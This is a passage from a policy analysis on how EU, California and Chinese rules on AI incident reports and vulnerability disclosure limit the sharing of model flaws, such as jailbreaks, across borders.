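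The Code gives the AI Office information about versions that matter to the EU, but it doesn't require the company to fix a version in Kenya or warn the Kenyan government. A published summary of the Model Report might help people there, but the company can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets, and the summary doesn't have to list every version.

California's incident reports are confidential. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign regulators. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. The summary could show that incidents are becoming more common, but it would come too late and contain too little detail to help another country find a known weakness in its own version.

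Chinese law may restrict the sharing of some flaws. Rules on software vulnerabilities that took effect in September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid researchers to share details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw. If it does, a researcher in Shanghai could report it to the American company that made the model, but not to a testing institute in London or Singapore.
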